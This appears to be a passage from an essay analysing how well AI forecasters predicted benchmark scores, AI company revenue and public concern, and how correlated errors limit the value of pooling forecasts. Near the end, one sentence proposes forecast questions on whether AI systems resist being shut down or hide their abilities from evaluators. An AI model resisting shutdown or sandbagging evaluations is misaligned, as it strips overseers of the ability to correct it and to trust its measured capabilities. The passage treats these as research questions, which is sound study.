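| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
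| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters did not consistently guess too high or too low. They were nearly right about two of the tests, too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Cotra, the person forum users named most often in 2022 as a source on timelines, came third out of 421, so deferring to her on these questions would have worked well.

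With so many people, private errors mostly cancel in the median, so the median's misses directly measure shared error. On the four tests scored in percentages, the median missed by +7, −20, −13 and −1 points, a typical error of about 12 points. If individuals typically strayed 15 points from the median, the effective number of judges would be at most 2.5, and if they strayed 25 points, it would be at most 5.1. Four questions are far too few for a reliable figure, but the only other number needed from each question is the spread of individual answers.

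Even here, some of the shared error may come from flaws in the benchmark. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held back scores on SWE-bench Verified, because it believed only 5–10% of the problems were faulty. In February 2026, however, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59% of those 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. These faults could limit an honest score to about 84%, in which case a forecast of 88% would have been wrong more because of the benchmark than because of the forecasters' judgment.

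The most detailed predictions from inside the community are in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and soon surpass humans. Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters whom forum users followed in 2022, helped write it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as it had predicted. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but the group trusted that figure less because almost half of the predictions concerned computing power.

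Their misses overlap with those of the 421 forecasters. They expected 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. Unlike the survey's respondents, they came close on revenue, predicting $18 billion for the leading company when OpenAI reached about $20 billion. They had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research, and most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. (The authors graded themselves, although they published the numbers for others to check.)

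The grading also revealed an error in a graph published with the scenario, which showed the wrong path for how long a coding task AI systems could complete. Actual progress was 1.04 times the pace that the authors' model implied, but only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph. Everyone who took a forecast from the graph would have made the same error.

### Errors common to everyone and errors of one lineage

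Comparing the results helps separate mistakes that nearly all forecasters made from those particular to one tradition. The results include those of an older Metaculus competition, described in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

| Forecasters | Scores on AI tests | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Too low | Computing power and number of publications too high |
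| Tournament specialists and superforecasters, 2022 | Too low | Climate technology too high |
| Institute's expert panel, late 2025 | Too low on one test | |
| AI Digest respondents | Two about right, two too low, one too high | Revenue too low, public concern too high |
| *AI 2027* authors | Too high on one test | Revenue slightly too low, company valuation and research speed-up too high |

The most widely shared error is underestimating AI's test scores. Superforecasters with few ties to the community made it, as did specialists and, on some tests, the community's own members. The community's founding texts can't be the main source, because many of the people who made the error had never relied on them. A more likely source is the habit of expecting gradual change, or the difficulty of predicting a technology that improved unusually fast.

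The evidence for an error specific to the community is weaker. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, as its authors' assumptions would suggest, and the AI Digest respondents also overestimated progress on the same software test. But the AI Digest respondents underestimated results in cybersecurity, computer use and revenue, which a simple bias toward expecting fast progress would not explain. The groups also forecast at different times and over different periods. Predicting a score one year ahead, knowing the latest result, is much easier than predicting it three years ahead, so the AI Digest respondents' better record on tests may not reflect better judgement.

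Whether pooling helps depends on the direction of the errors. The superforecasters' median for the price of hydrogen was $3 too low, and the specialists' was $4 too low. Their average is $4.00, which is $3.50 too low and worse than the superforecasters' median alone. If the specialists had instead been $3 too high, at $10.50, the average would have been exactly right. If each group counts as one judge and they are equally accurate, then by the averaging formula the pair is worth 1.33 judges when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, and four when ρ is −0.5.

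If *AI 2027* usually overestimates the pace of AI progress and mainstream experts usually underestimate it, one forecast from each camp is more informative than many from either. Constant biases wouldn't appear in ρ, but opposite ones cancel in the same way.

Nobody knows whether specialists and superforecasters err in opposite directions on extinction caused by AI. Averaging the tournament's two medians in log-odds gives 1.1%. If the true probability lies between the medians, that average is off by at most 1.05 in log-odds, half the distance between them. But if both groups are too low, as they were when forecasting AI test results, the average is further from the truth than the specialists' median, and if both are too high, it is further than the superforecasters'.

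### The missing correlation matrix

None of these studies reports how strongly individual forecasters' errors correlate, and no one appears to have published such a matrix for AI forecasters. Medians and average scores can't replace it. An analyst who wanted to build one would need

- each person's forecast on each question, under an anonymous code that stays the same throughout;
- forecasts made on the same date, before the forecasters saw one another's numbers;
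- a hundred or more resolved questions that nearly everyone answered, on subjects varied enough that one advance in AI doesn't settle most of them;
- a record of what each person had read about AI risk, where they worked and whom they deferred to.

Some of the questions should also test steps in the argument for catastrophe, such as whether AI systems resist being shut down or hide their abilities from evaluators. Otherwise the matrix would mostly describe how well people predict test scores.

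With these data, the analyst could compare the average correlation between members of the community, ρw, with the average correlation between members and outsiders, ρb. Bad luck, faulty tests and difficult questions affect both figures, so the difference between them better indicates how much the community's own sources add to the correlation among members. The smaller this difference, the less there is to gain from adding an outsider instead of another member.

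The 2022 tournament has enough people for this estimate but too few questions. If the true effective number were 3.3, an estimate from all 38 resolved questions would usually fall between 2.6 and 4.9. An estimate from only ten AI questions could fall anywhere from 2.1 to 8.8. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. The institute's monthly panel could produce a usable matrix sooner. It is due to run until 2028, and 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered both the first and the eighth survey. The institute would need to match their forecasts to what they had read.
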